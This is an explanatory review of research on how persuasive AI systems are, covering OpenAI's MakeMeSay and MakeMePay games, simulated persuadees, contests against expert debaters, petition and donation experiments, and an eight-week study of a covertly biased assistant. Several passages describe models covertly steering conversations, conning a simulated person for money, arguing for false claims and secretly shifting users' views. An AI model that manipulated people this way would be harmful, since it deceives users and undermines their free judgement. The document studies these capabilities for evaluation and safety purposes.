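In MakeMeSay, the persuader receives a secret codeword, such as "crate", and tries to make the other player say it. The persuader wins if the other player says the word first and then can't identify it when asked. The game tests whether a model can covertly steer a conversation, which message ratings and opinion surveys don't measure. OpenAI's o3-mini won 73% of its games. But saying "crate" doesn't harm the person who says it, so winning is weak evidence that a model could talk someone into a harmful decision.

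In MakeMePay, the persuader plays a con artist, and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100. OpenAI reports both how often GPT-4o pays and how much of the money it gives away.

| Persuader | Conversations with a payment | Share of all money obtained | Average payment, when there was one |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 before safety measures | 24% | 5% | about $21 |
| o1 after safety measures | 27% | 4% | about $15 |
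| o3-mini before safety measures | 79% | 9% | about $11 |

The safety measures made o1 get payments slightly more often but get slightly less money. Compared with either version of o1, o3-mini gets payments about three times as often but only about twice as much money. The payments are also imaginary, and GPT-4o may give away imaginary money more freely than a person would give away their own. Researchers can run such games with people and real donations, but ethics limits how much they can let participants lose.

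### Simulated persuadees and AI judges

Researchers can measure persuasion by using an AI model in place of the person being persuaded. They give the model a character to play and either ask it whether its view has changed or have a second model judge the conversation. This lets them run thousands of conversations inexpensively, including some that would be unethical to try on people.

The benchmark *A Thousand Faces* (Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) tries to give such characters more realistic reasons for their opinions. For example, two people may both find camping exhausting, one because of a leaking tent and the other because she had to do all the shopping, driving and cooking. A better tent might persuade the first but not the second. Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou ran one persuader, a DeepSeek model using the simplest of three strategies, on this benchmark and three others. They also changed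 the model that played the persuadee and judged success.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek as persuadee and judge | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSPIRED | 99.3% | 78.8% | 85.2% |
| CToMPersu | 80.0% | 65.1% | 72.1% |
| DailyPersuasion | 78.1% | 67.8% | 75.9% |
| A Thousand Faces | 19.5% | 25.2% | 4.9% |

The same persuader thus succeeded between 5% and 99% of the time, partly because definitions of success differed. *A Thousand Faces* counts only explicit acceptance with no unmet conditions, so "I'd go if someone else cooked" would be a failure. Because the persuadee and the judge changed together, the table can't show whether Qwen played more stubborn characters or judged them more strictly. Relative results were steadier, with the three strategies finishing in the same order with all three models on *A Thousand Faces*. A simulated persuadee may therefore help a developer choose between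 strategies, but a success rate of 80% or 5% doesn't indicate how often the persuader would succeed with people.

To find out whether models change their minds as people do, Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used 3,016 pairs of real replies from r/ChangeMyView. In each pair, one reply had earned a delta from the poster and the other had not. Eight models played the poster and decided, one reply at a time, whether it had changed their view. They were wrong 41–46% of the time. The researchers summarise agreement with Cohen's kappa,

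κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of judgements that match the poster's and p_e is the share expected by chance. Because half of the replies had earned a delta, p_e is 0.5. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right 58.9% of the time, so its kappa was (0.589 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

The models also erred in different directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about three-quarters of the replies that had failed to persuade the real poster, while GLM-4.7 rejected about three-fifths of those that had succeeded. A persuader would therefore look much better if tested on Gemini than on GLM. People responded more to replies that introduced new content, whereas the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. Human outsiders might also be bad at guessing which replies earned deltas, which would be a problem for OpenAI's evaluators too.

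AI judges do better when they only have to compare the quality of arguments. In one check with 211 human verdicts on pairs of arguments, GPT-4o agreed with the human choice 77% of the time. That supports using AI judges in place of human raters, but it doesn't show that they can predict whose mind an argument will change. A simulated persuadee also has to do more than sound human. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes how researchers sometimes defend simulations by showing that raters can't tell the text from a person's. A model could pass that test and still be persuaded by different arguments than a person would be.

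### Formal rules of argument

Some researchers want to know how well a persuader argues, separately from whether anyone likes the result. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) introduces a platform that treats a debate as a series of permitted moves. A debater can make a claim, ask why, give reasons, question a statement, concede a point or withdraw one. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's main claim or withdrawing their own.

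Thirteen computer science students and nine AI set-ups, based on GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, took part in 192 debates on government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The researchers then showed pairs of short excerpts to 3,234 people, who made 9,702 judgements about which speaker was more persuasive. They ranked the debaters twice, by formal results and by these judgements, using the Bradley–Terry model,

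P(i beats j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ),

which gives each debater a strength θ that best explains who won against whom.

The nine AI set-ups took the first nine places for perceived persuasiveness. Under the formal rules, people held five of the top ten places (the paper's text gives six, but its table lists five). A student came first under those rules but 15th with the readers. The AI set-up that readers found most persuasive, a version of GPT-4o with several cooperating agents and a database of arguments, came 13th under the formal rules.

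Robinson and colleagues conclude that AI models sound more persuasive than their arguments deserve. Their experiment gives only limited support for this, because the formal score depends heavily on a debater's willingness to admit defeat. Each model decided for itself whether it had made a concession that should lose the debate. A debater that never concedes can't lose, however bad its arguments, while a model trained to be agreeable may give in too early. The debates covered a single topic, not every pair of debaters met, and the researchers did no significance tests. The formal method is also limited as a measure of persuasion, because an argument can obey every rule without convincing anyone.

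### How much the methods agree

In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published automated tests on the same 15 models. The tasks included persuading a simulated person to eat less meat, rewriting a text to make it more persuasive, arguing for a false claim, and OpenAI's two games. The researchers used the same simulated persuadee and the same AI judge in every test that needed one, which should have made the results agree more.

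Seven different models came first on at least one test. For the eight tests that gave consistent results when repeated, the average rank correlation between tests was only 0.25. Measurement error explains little of the disagreement, since correcting for it raised the average only to 0.29. The correlation was 0.35 among the ten smaller models and 0.00 among the five most capable. Some of this drop is expected, because correlations shrink when models are similar in ability, and five models is a very small sample. The drop is still a serious problem for regulators, who care most about the leading models.

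Part of the disagreement comes from refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of rational persuasion, but it scored zero on MakeMeSay because it refused every game. Excluding refused or empty attempts raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. Less obvious refusals also lower scores. When told to argue for a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead in 64% of its paragraphs. In the paragraphs where it did argue for the claim, it convinced the simulated persuadee 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all models. Its low overall score on that test came much more from refusing to mislead than from any lack of ability.

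The five tests of rational persuasion had an average correlation of 0.56, and models with greater general ability clearly did better on four of them. The three tests of manipulation had an average correlation of only 0.03. With so few tests, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but it fits the evidence that models cannot be ranked on a single scale of persuasion. A model's rank at writing political arguments should not be used to estimate its rank at conning people.

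All nine tests were automated, so they do not show how much the results of experiments with people would differ. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend using several tasks that match the risk in question, reporting refusals separately from success, and checking the results against human judgements.

### What a sound test reports

A reader needs at least seven pieces of information to interpret a persuasion score. The two tests on r/ChangeMyView provide only some of them.

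| What to report | OpenAI's test | The Zurich experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Grades from people who were not the persuadees | Deltas from the persuadees |
| Control | None, since it measures no change of opinion | No posts assigned at random to get only human replies |
| Human comparison group | Replies that OpenAI considered persuasive | Members with at least 30 comments in a year |
| Time allowed | Not reported | AI replies posted after about 15 minutes, no limit for people |
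| Effort to draw out the model's ability | Not reported for this test | Best of 16 drafts, with personal data in one group |
| Follow-up | None | None |
| Accuracy of claims | Not reported | Not reported, and some identities were false |

A model can write several times as much as a person in the same conversation. Tests can therefore compare how persuasive each side is in a fixed time, such as ten minutes, or with the same number of words. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they can give different results. In the 2026 contests, AI systems beat champion debaters in ordinary timed conversations, but the two sides did about equally well once the debaters had been coached and the AI had to keep its messages as short as theirs.

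How hard testers should work to get a model's best performance depends on the purpose of the test. OpenAI says in the o3-mini system card that its results are probably lower bounds, because better prompts or more tools could raise them. For a safety assessment, testers should try hard, preferably with a version of the model that has not yet had its final safety training. For a fair comparison with people, the human persuaders should get preparation and incentives too.

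A follow-up shows whether the change lasts. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the reduction remained two months later. *Science* has since flagged the paper over problems with its methods and is evaluating a reanalysis, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. According to the journal's notice, the reanalysis results match the original ones in direction, significance and size. Researchers should also report how many people dropped out of each group, since those who felt manipulated may be the least likely to return.

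Accuracy has to be measured separately, because persuasion scores do not penalise false statements. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, instructing GPT-4o to use facts made it more persuasive but less accurate. If the study had measured only the change in opinion, this would have looked like a pure improvement.

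## AI systems compared with human persuaders

In text conversations, AI systems now change more opinions than any group of people researchers have tested against them, including champion debaters. Until 2025, most experiments that gave people and AI the same persuasion task found that they were about equally persuasive, or that AI was more persuasive only under particular conditions.

### Earlier comparisons

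In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another participant, and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after. Some opponents could see the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics.

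With this personal information, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with human opponents who had no such information. This odds ratio of 1.81 means that when GPT-4 and a human opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time (1.81 / 2.81). Without the information, the share was 55%, and the difference from 50% could easily be due to chance.

The paper originally reported that personal information made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive. Salvi and colleagues withdrew this claim in an *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error that produced a p-value of 0.04 instead of 0.07. The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than ordinary human opponents, but it doesn't show that the information was the reason.

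Those opponents also earned nothing extra for being persuasive. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders for success. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. A persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chatted with them and argued for an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong.

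| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the answer the persuader argued for | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| The same, when that answer was right | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The same, when that answer was wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when human persuaders argued for wrong answers, and to 55.1% when Claude did.

Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank from about 13 points at the start of the quiz to about 4 points by the tenth question. Most of the decline came when Claude argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had confidently kept the right answer against Claude's advice, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Quiz takers did not lose trust in human persuaders in this way. An experiment with one conversation per person cannot detect this effect. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no clear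 overall lead over the human persuaders.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven experiments, including both of these. Across 17,422 participants, the average difference between AI and people was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. But the experiments were very different, ranging from GPT-3 writing a short message about vaccines to Claude 3.7 discussing politics. About three-quarters of the variation in results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than sampling error.

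*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes most of these differences to the model, the topic, and whether the AI wrote one message or held a conversation. Tadepalli argues that this is why newer experiments, with leading models in live conversation, find AI ahead. This may be right, but the analysis behind it estimates six numbers from only 12 results. The analysis also implies that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models, which suggests it is fitting noise. Experiments with newer models and better human persuaders provide much stronger evidence.

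### Five groups of human persuaders

The largest such comparison is *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), released in June and revised in November. It includes the persuasion tournament for online workers and four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees.

In the first three experiments, persuadees rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI. The researchers did not tell them which it was. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers told these models to rely on facts and evidence, the strategy that had worked best in the 2025 study of 76,977 British adults.

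The researchers worked hard to get the best out of the human experts. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policy positions to argue for, and every other group had to use the same ones. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and the median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career.

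| Human group | People | Pay | Preparation | Attitude effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about £8 per conversation | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | Issues sent 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
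| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about £8.50 per conversation | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about £10 per conversation | 16 hours of paid preparation, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The bonus for each conversation depended on how persuasive the human persuader was relative to AI, and someone who matched it would have earned £15. AI was also more persuasive than humans in 45 of the 49 subgroups of persuadees the researchers examined, which were based on traits such as age, politics and personality.

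The coaching was unusually thorough. Debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. (The analysis that compares debaters before and after coaching puts AI's lead at 6.0 points before and 4.1 after, so the 4.6 in the table is not the right starting point for measuring the improvement.)

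Tadepalli's summary that the best AI systems now out-persuade the best humans researchers can find is slightly overstated, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians. The canvassers also did no better than the tournament winners, who were online workers with a few hours of practice. Either thousands of conversations in the street add little skill, or much of that skill doesn't help in a text chat, where nobody can see a face or hear a tone of voice. If the second explanation is right, the canvassers' result is weak evidence of how AI compares with them in person.

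The set-up also restricted human persuaders in ways that did not affect the AI. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep people from using AI-written text, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with prepared answers would be faster. All the conversations were also between strangers, although people often take advice from friends, relatives or doctors they already trust.

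### The effect of length and speed

Elite debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write one. AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. To test how much length and speed mattered, the researchers added a version of AI that waited about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words.

When AI was limited to human length and speed, it was as persuasive as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). These limits made it 4.2 points less persuasive. Linch sceptically describes the tie as the result of adding help for the humans and handicaps for the AI until the two sides matched.

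AI limited to human length and speed tied with the coached debaters, who were the strongest human group. AI needs its extra output to beat experts, but probably not to beat most people. The coached debaters had an effect of 9.7 points and the random online workers had 4.7, so the limited AI would still lead ordinary people by about 5 points, though this is approximate because it compares results from two different experiments. The earlier debates with GPT-4 also suggest that AI can beat most people without writing more, since Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and its human opponents wrote more.

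### Why more claims persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive than people because it gives more information. An automated fact-checker counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation from AI at full length, and about 12 from the version with limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

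The persuadees' ratings fit this explanation. With the limits, their ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only about half as much.

Some evidence also counts against the explanation. An increase of 54%, or about 1.6 claims, means the coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation. The version of AI with limits made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive, so the number of claims cannot fully explain persuasiveness. The debaters may have chosen better claims, or responded more closely to what the other person had said.

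The researchers measured the number of claims but changed it only by limiting the AI, and those limits changed message length and speed together. The slower, shorter messages also gave people more time to think of objections. The limits made the AI seem more human, by 7.5 points, which may itself affect persuasion. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which everyone talked to an AI, but some people were told that it was a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many of them saw no point in arguing with something that could not be persuaded.

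People in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment may have argued back more because the slower AI seemed human. If so, part of the 4.2-point loss came from that rather than from the missing information. Salvi and colleagues also found that people moved further towards the views of opponents they believed were AI. But adjusting for this belief hardly changed GPT-4's lead, so the belief is unlikely to be the full explanation.

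The quiz experiment supported a different explanation. Claude's use of extremely confident words such as "completely" and "totally" accounted for some of its lead. Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with about 14 for human persuaders, but this difference did not clearly account for its lead. In the 2026 study, however, AI persuaders used fewer extremely confident words than people did, and adjusting for these words did not reduce AI's lead. The results may differ because a quiz taker deciding between two answers looks mainly for confidence, while someone deciding what to think about a policy needs reasons.

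The number of claims also seems to matter when people do the persuading. In late 2025, a researcher quoted in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* called it an open question why facts made chatbots more persuasive but not humans. In the 2026 study, however, human persuaders who made more claims were more persuasive. Those who said they had relied mainly on facts still did no better than those who had relied on stories, shared values or listening, perhaps because people cannot type many facts in a minute and a half.

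### Accurate and inaccurate claims

Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Persuadees were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with how strongly persuadees felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

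The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that the errors in the 2025 study do not imply that false claims persuade better. A persuader who tries to make as many claims as possible may run out of true ones and start making false ones.

The number of true claims available also depends on the position being argued. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. When the AI was free to lie, it could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. But telling it to use only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies. This would be expected if persuasion depends on the number of claims, because few facts support a false theory. A rule against false claims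 can therefore protect people who cannot spot such claims themselves, as long as the developer or user wants the AI to follow it.

### Whether higher output counts as higher ability

People disagree about whether AI should be called a better persuader if it wins by writing more. One view is that it should, because a persuader's job is to change minds, and nobody discounts a debater's victory because she thinks and speaks quickly. Human intelligence tests such as the WAIS-5 also reward speed. Making 37 relevant claims about a policy takes a lot of knowledge, so AI's output is not just padding.

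The other answer is that ability should mean what a persuader can do when given the same opportunity as others. If one lawyer may file 300 pages and the other only 50, a win for the first doesn't prove that she is the better lawyer. Typing was the main limit on how much the debaters could say. At 150 words a minute, a normal speaking rate, a debater could say about 240 words in the 95 seconds it took to type 54. Much of AI's advantage in output could disappear in a spoken conversation, because AI would also have to speak at a rate people can follow.

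Both answers are consistent with the data, and which is more useful depends on what someone wants to predict. The full-length result is the right one for a website where people chat with an AI for as long as they like, because no one will limit the AI there. The result with limits is probably closer to what would happen in phone calls or on platforms with short messages. Neither experiment tested speech, and rapport or a speaker's standing might also help human persuaders more in speech than in text.

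Researchers could narrow the disagreement by letting human debaters paste in arguments they had written beforehand, so that they could send 300 words as quickly as AI does. If the debaters then caught up, AI's lead would be mostly due to typing speed; otherwise, AI would also be better at choosing what to say.

### Two percentiles from the same data

These results can be turned into a human percentile in two ways, and the two numbers are very far apart.

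The first way is to rank AI among persuaders, which requires knowing how much people differ in persuasive skill. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points between persuaders. They found no measurable differences among the elite debaters, so they used the 0.7 from the other groups as a cautious substitute. AI's lead over the debaters is 4.6 points, or 4.6 / 0.7 = 6.6 standard deviations. They calculate that AI would rank above more than 99.9% of new persuaders from any of the groups in the first two experiments. The highest estimate for any individual was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for AI in the same analysis.

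The second way is to compare single conversations, as a win rate does. Opinions move by very different amounts from one conversation to the next, mostly because persuadees differ. Suppose that the standard deviation of these changes is 20 points. This figure is an assumption for the example, not a result of the study. If the changes follow bell curves, the chance that a random AI conversation moves someone further than a random human one is

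P = Φ[d / (σ√2)],

where d is AI's lead, σ is the assumed 20 points, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a value. For the debaters, this is Φ(4.6 / 28.3), or 56%.

| Human group | AI's lead (points) | AI's percentile among persuaders, spread of 0.7 points | The same, if the spread were 3 points | Share of random pairs of conversations AI wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 8.2 | above 99.9 | 99.7 | 61% |
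| Professional canvassers | 5.9 | above 99.9 | 98 | 58% |
| Tournament winners | 5.6 | above 99.9 | 97 | 58% |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 | above 99.9 | 94 | 56% |

The same experiment shows both that AI is more persuasive than 99.9% of elite debaters and that it does better than an elite debater only slightly more than half the time. The first result averages over many conversations, which removes the differences between persuadees, while the second keeps them.

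The assumed 20 points is realistic for at least one similar experiment. In the quiz, the share of questions on which each person followed their persuader had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. Claude's lead was 7.6 points, so the formula gives a 61% chance that a random quiz taker paired with Claude followed their persuader more often than a random one paired with a human.

The 99.9% figure for AI's rank among persuaders is uncertain. Each debater held only about 18 conversations, and with a standard deviation of 20 points per conversation, each debater's average has a standard error of almost 5 points. This makes differences of one or two points between people hard to detect. The tournament results also raise doubts about the estimate that debaters' skill has a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. The top tenth of a bell curve averages about 1.75 standard deviations above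 the mean, so even a perfect tournament would find people only 1.2 points better than average. The actual winners were 2.5 points better than random online workers. Practice and bonuses may explain the difference, or people may vary by more than 0.7 points. If the standard deviation were 3 points, AI would be at the 94th percentile of debaters.

The share of pairs can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a skilled persuader look almost unskilled. By the same formula, an elite debater does better than a random online worker in only 55% of pairs. To reach OpenAI's superhuman threshold, a 95% win rate, AI would need a lead of about 47 points here. No realistic persuader could achieve that, so the threshold would be useless for a test that measures changes in opinion.

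Neither percentile measures how far AI moves people. If AI's lead, the spread between persuaders and the spread between conversations were all ten times smaller, both percentiles would stay the same, but AI would lead the debaters by less than half a point on a 100-point scale. Judging how much difference it makes to use AI instead of a debater requires the effect sizes, which are about 13 points for AI and 8 for debaters.

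### Donations to Save the Children

Persuadees can change a rating without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment used real money. Persuadees received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the same charity from 2016 to 2023. The researchers told Claude to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve, a strategy that had worked in earlier experiments with petitions and other political actions.

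Compared with a control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Claude's effect was about three times as large, although the ratio is imprecise because the interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with Claude, and those who gave also gave more.

Linch objects that donations of a fraction of a pound may not generalise to real decisions about giving. According to the firm's own records, it raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. Those donors gave their own money, while participants in the experiment gave from a bonus they had just received. The canvassers have had years to practise winning commitments of about £36, and may be much better at that than at persuading someone by text to give 50 pence. The experiment is good evidence that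 AI's lead extends beyond stated opinions, but weak evidence about larger sums.

### How long the effects last

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the persuadees again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their opinions a second time, 5 to 10 months after their conversations.

| | Right after the conversation (points) | 5 to 10 months later (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
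| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |

AI's effect had shrunk by about 85% but was still detectable, while the human persuaders' effect was not. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that people who had merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear would be unlikely to show any effect months later. This is a fair point about the remaining effect, but we can't tell from it how much of the initial 12.9 points was a real change of opinion that faded and how much was politeness.

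About four and a half months later, the same people received another £1 and chose again how much to donate. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a measurable effect on this decision, and the difference between them was 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0.

A persuader that can talk to the same person every week might not need any one conversation to have a lasting effect. No one has yet tested whether repeated conversations keep an opinion in place or push it further. The quiz experiment suggests that they could also weaken the persuader's influence, since Claude lost much of its own within ten questions once people had caught it giving bad advice.

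## From changed opinions to actions and influence outside experiments

In paid experiments, AI conversations move opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. How much power over people this gives an AI system, or whoever controls it, depends on whether they act on their new opinions and whether they would have talked to it without being paid. A rough formula separates the parts:

people changed = people contacted × share who engage × effect on those who engage.

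The contests between AI and expert debaters measured only the last part, and they measured it in opinions.

### Petitions and donations

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults that tested whether AI can get people to sign real petitions and give money. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a model such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers had told the model to win a signature without revealing that aim. The petitions concerned causes such as nuclear disarmament, protecting trees and letting asylum seekers work. To sign one, people had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind it. A control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic.

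| Behaviour | Effect in September 2025 | Effect in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directing charity money to the organisation behind the petition | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of own bonus donated to the organisation | +4.9 points (8 pence) | not tested |
| Clicks in a repetitive task that raised money for it | +2.3 clicks | not tested |

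The result for clicks came partly from a single petition, on child poverty, and was no longer significant without it. The increase in signatures between the two experiments doesn't show that newer models are more persuasive, because the researchers also changed the instructions and some of the petitions.

These actions take more effort than moving a slider on a survey, but not much more. Signing a petition takes a few minutes, and someone who signs one after a friendly chat might not change their vote or give up a day to campaign. The researchers reviewed other petition experiments and found that AI's effects were similar to those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, and in many cases larger. But some of those studies took place in the field, where canvassers had to find people willing to talk, while the researchers paid the people who talked to the AI systems.

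### Changing minds and prompting action

The instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues combined five models with three sets of instructions. Across these 15 conditions, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was only 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

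With so few conditions, both figures are very imprecise. The standard 95% intervals run from about −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79, so a substantial positive correlation is still possible. Random error in the measured effects also pulls correlations towards zero. In the second experiment, chance alone would produce about a third of the variation in signing between strategies. (The test statistic for differences between strategies was 22.4, and chance would give about 7.)

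Self-reported learning gives clearer evidence. People changed their opinions more in conditions where they reported learning more, but they didn't sign more often. Across the same 15 conditions, self-reported learning correlated at 0.87 with the effect on support and at −0.15 with the effect on signing. The correlations in the second experiment were almost the same, at 0.85 and −0.16.

The results for individual strategies fit this pattern. In the first experiment, telling a model to provide facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen instructions, but the effects on signing were nearly equal, at 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, the fact-based strategy was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at producing signatures.

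| Strategy in the second experiment | Effect on signing (points) |
|---|---|
| All strategies combined, with the model choosing among them | 23.7 |
| Making a concrete plan for when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Moving from shared values to small and then larger commitments | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

Even the worst strategy had a large effect on signing, so the choice of strategy mattered less than getting people into a conversation at all. The choice mattered much more for opinions, where effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations and some strategies had no significant effect.

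Opinions also moved mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who had. Someone who already wants to protect trees has little room to become more supportive, but may never have signed anything. This comparison was exploratory, though the researchers checked that the difference wasn't simply due to supporters already being at the top of the opinion scale.

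Persuasion therefore seems to include at least two abilities, changing minds and getting sympathetic people to act. A campaign that needs its own supporters to turn out could choose the wrong system if it relied on a test of opinion change. A system can be good at both, and Claude beat professional canvassers at changing opinions and at raising small donations. But a system's percentile at one ability is not evidence of its percentile at the other until someone has tested both.

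### Getting people to listen

Most people do not want to discuss politics with a chatbot, even for money. The Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅), summarizing a *Science* feature, reports that researchers at Yale bought Facebook advertisements offering a dollar to anyone who would talk with an AI about politics. The advertisements went to 8,000 people, and 73 of them (0.9%) exchanged at least two rounds of messages.

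A few campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections used AI chatbots to canvass voters by text message and had similar trouble. Tadepalli, who argues that AI persuasion has had little effect in the world, notes that one campaign reported replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Of those who replied, 10–20% stayed engaged for an hour or more.

Suppose a campaign texts 10,000 voters and 1.7% reply. If the chatbot raises support among those 170 people by 20 points, about as much as in the most successful paid experiments, it wins over 34 of them. Most of that effect would probably fade within months, as it did in the contests with human persuaders.

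By the same formula, a better persuader adds little when few people reply. AI's effect per conversation was 4.6 points larger than elite debaters' 8.3, or about 55% greater. A campaign using debaters could make up the difference by raising its reply rate from 1.7% to 2.6%. In their paper on those contests, Hackenburg and colleagues write that exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness. They add that platforms may tighten identity checks as AI improves, which would make it harder for AI persuaders to reach people.

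Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting people's attention the difficult one. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48–75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is only 25–52%, even though an AI conversation costs very little to produce, because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people.

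A campaign could instead put AI-written messages in posts and advertisements, which people see without agreeing to a conversation. But according to Simon, conversations were 41–52% more effective than single messages in the large 2025 study of 19 language models, depending on the model. A message therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation among people paid to read it, and many people scrolling through a feed won't read it.

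### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

An assistant that people use regularly already has an audience. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how far such an assistant could secretly shift its users' opinions. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

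In one group, the assistant argued against each user's view on universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and one of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. The researchers chose basic income because most Americans do not have firm opinions on it and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money.

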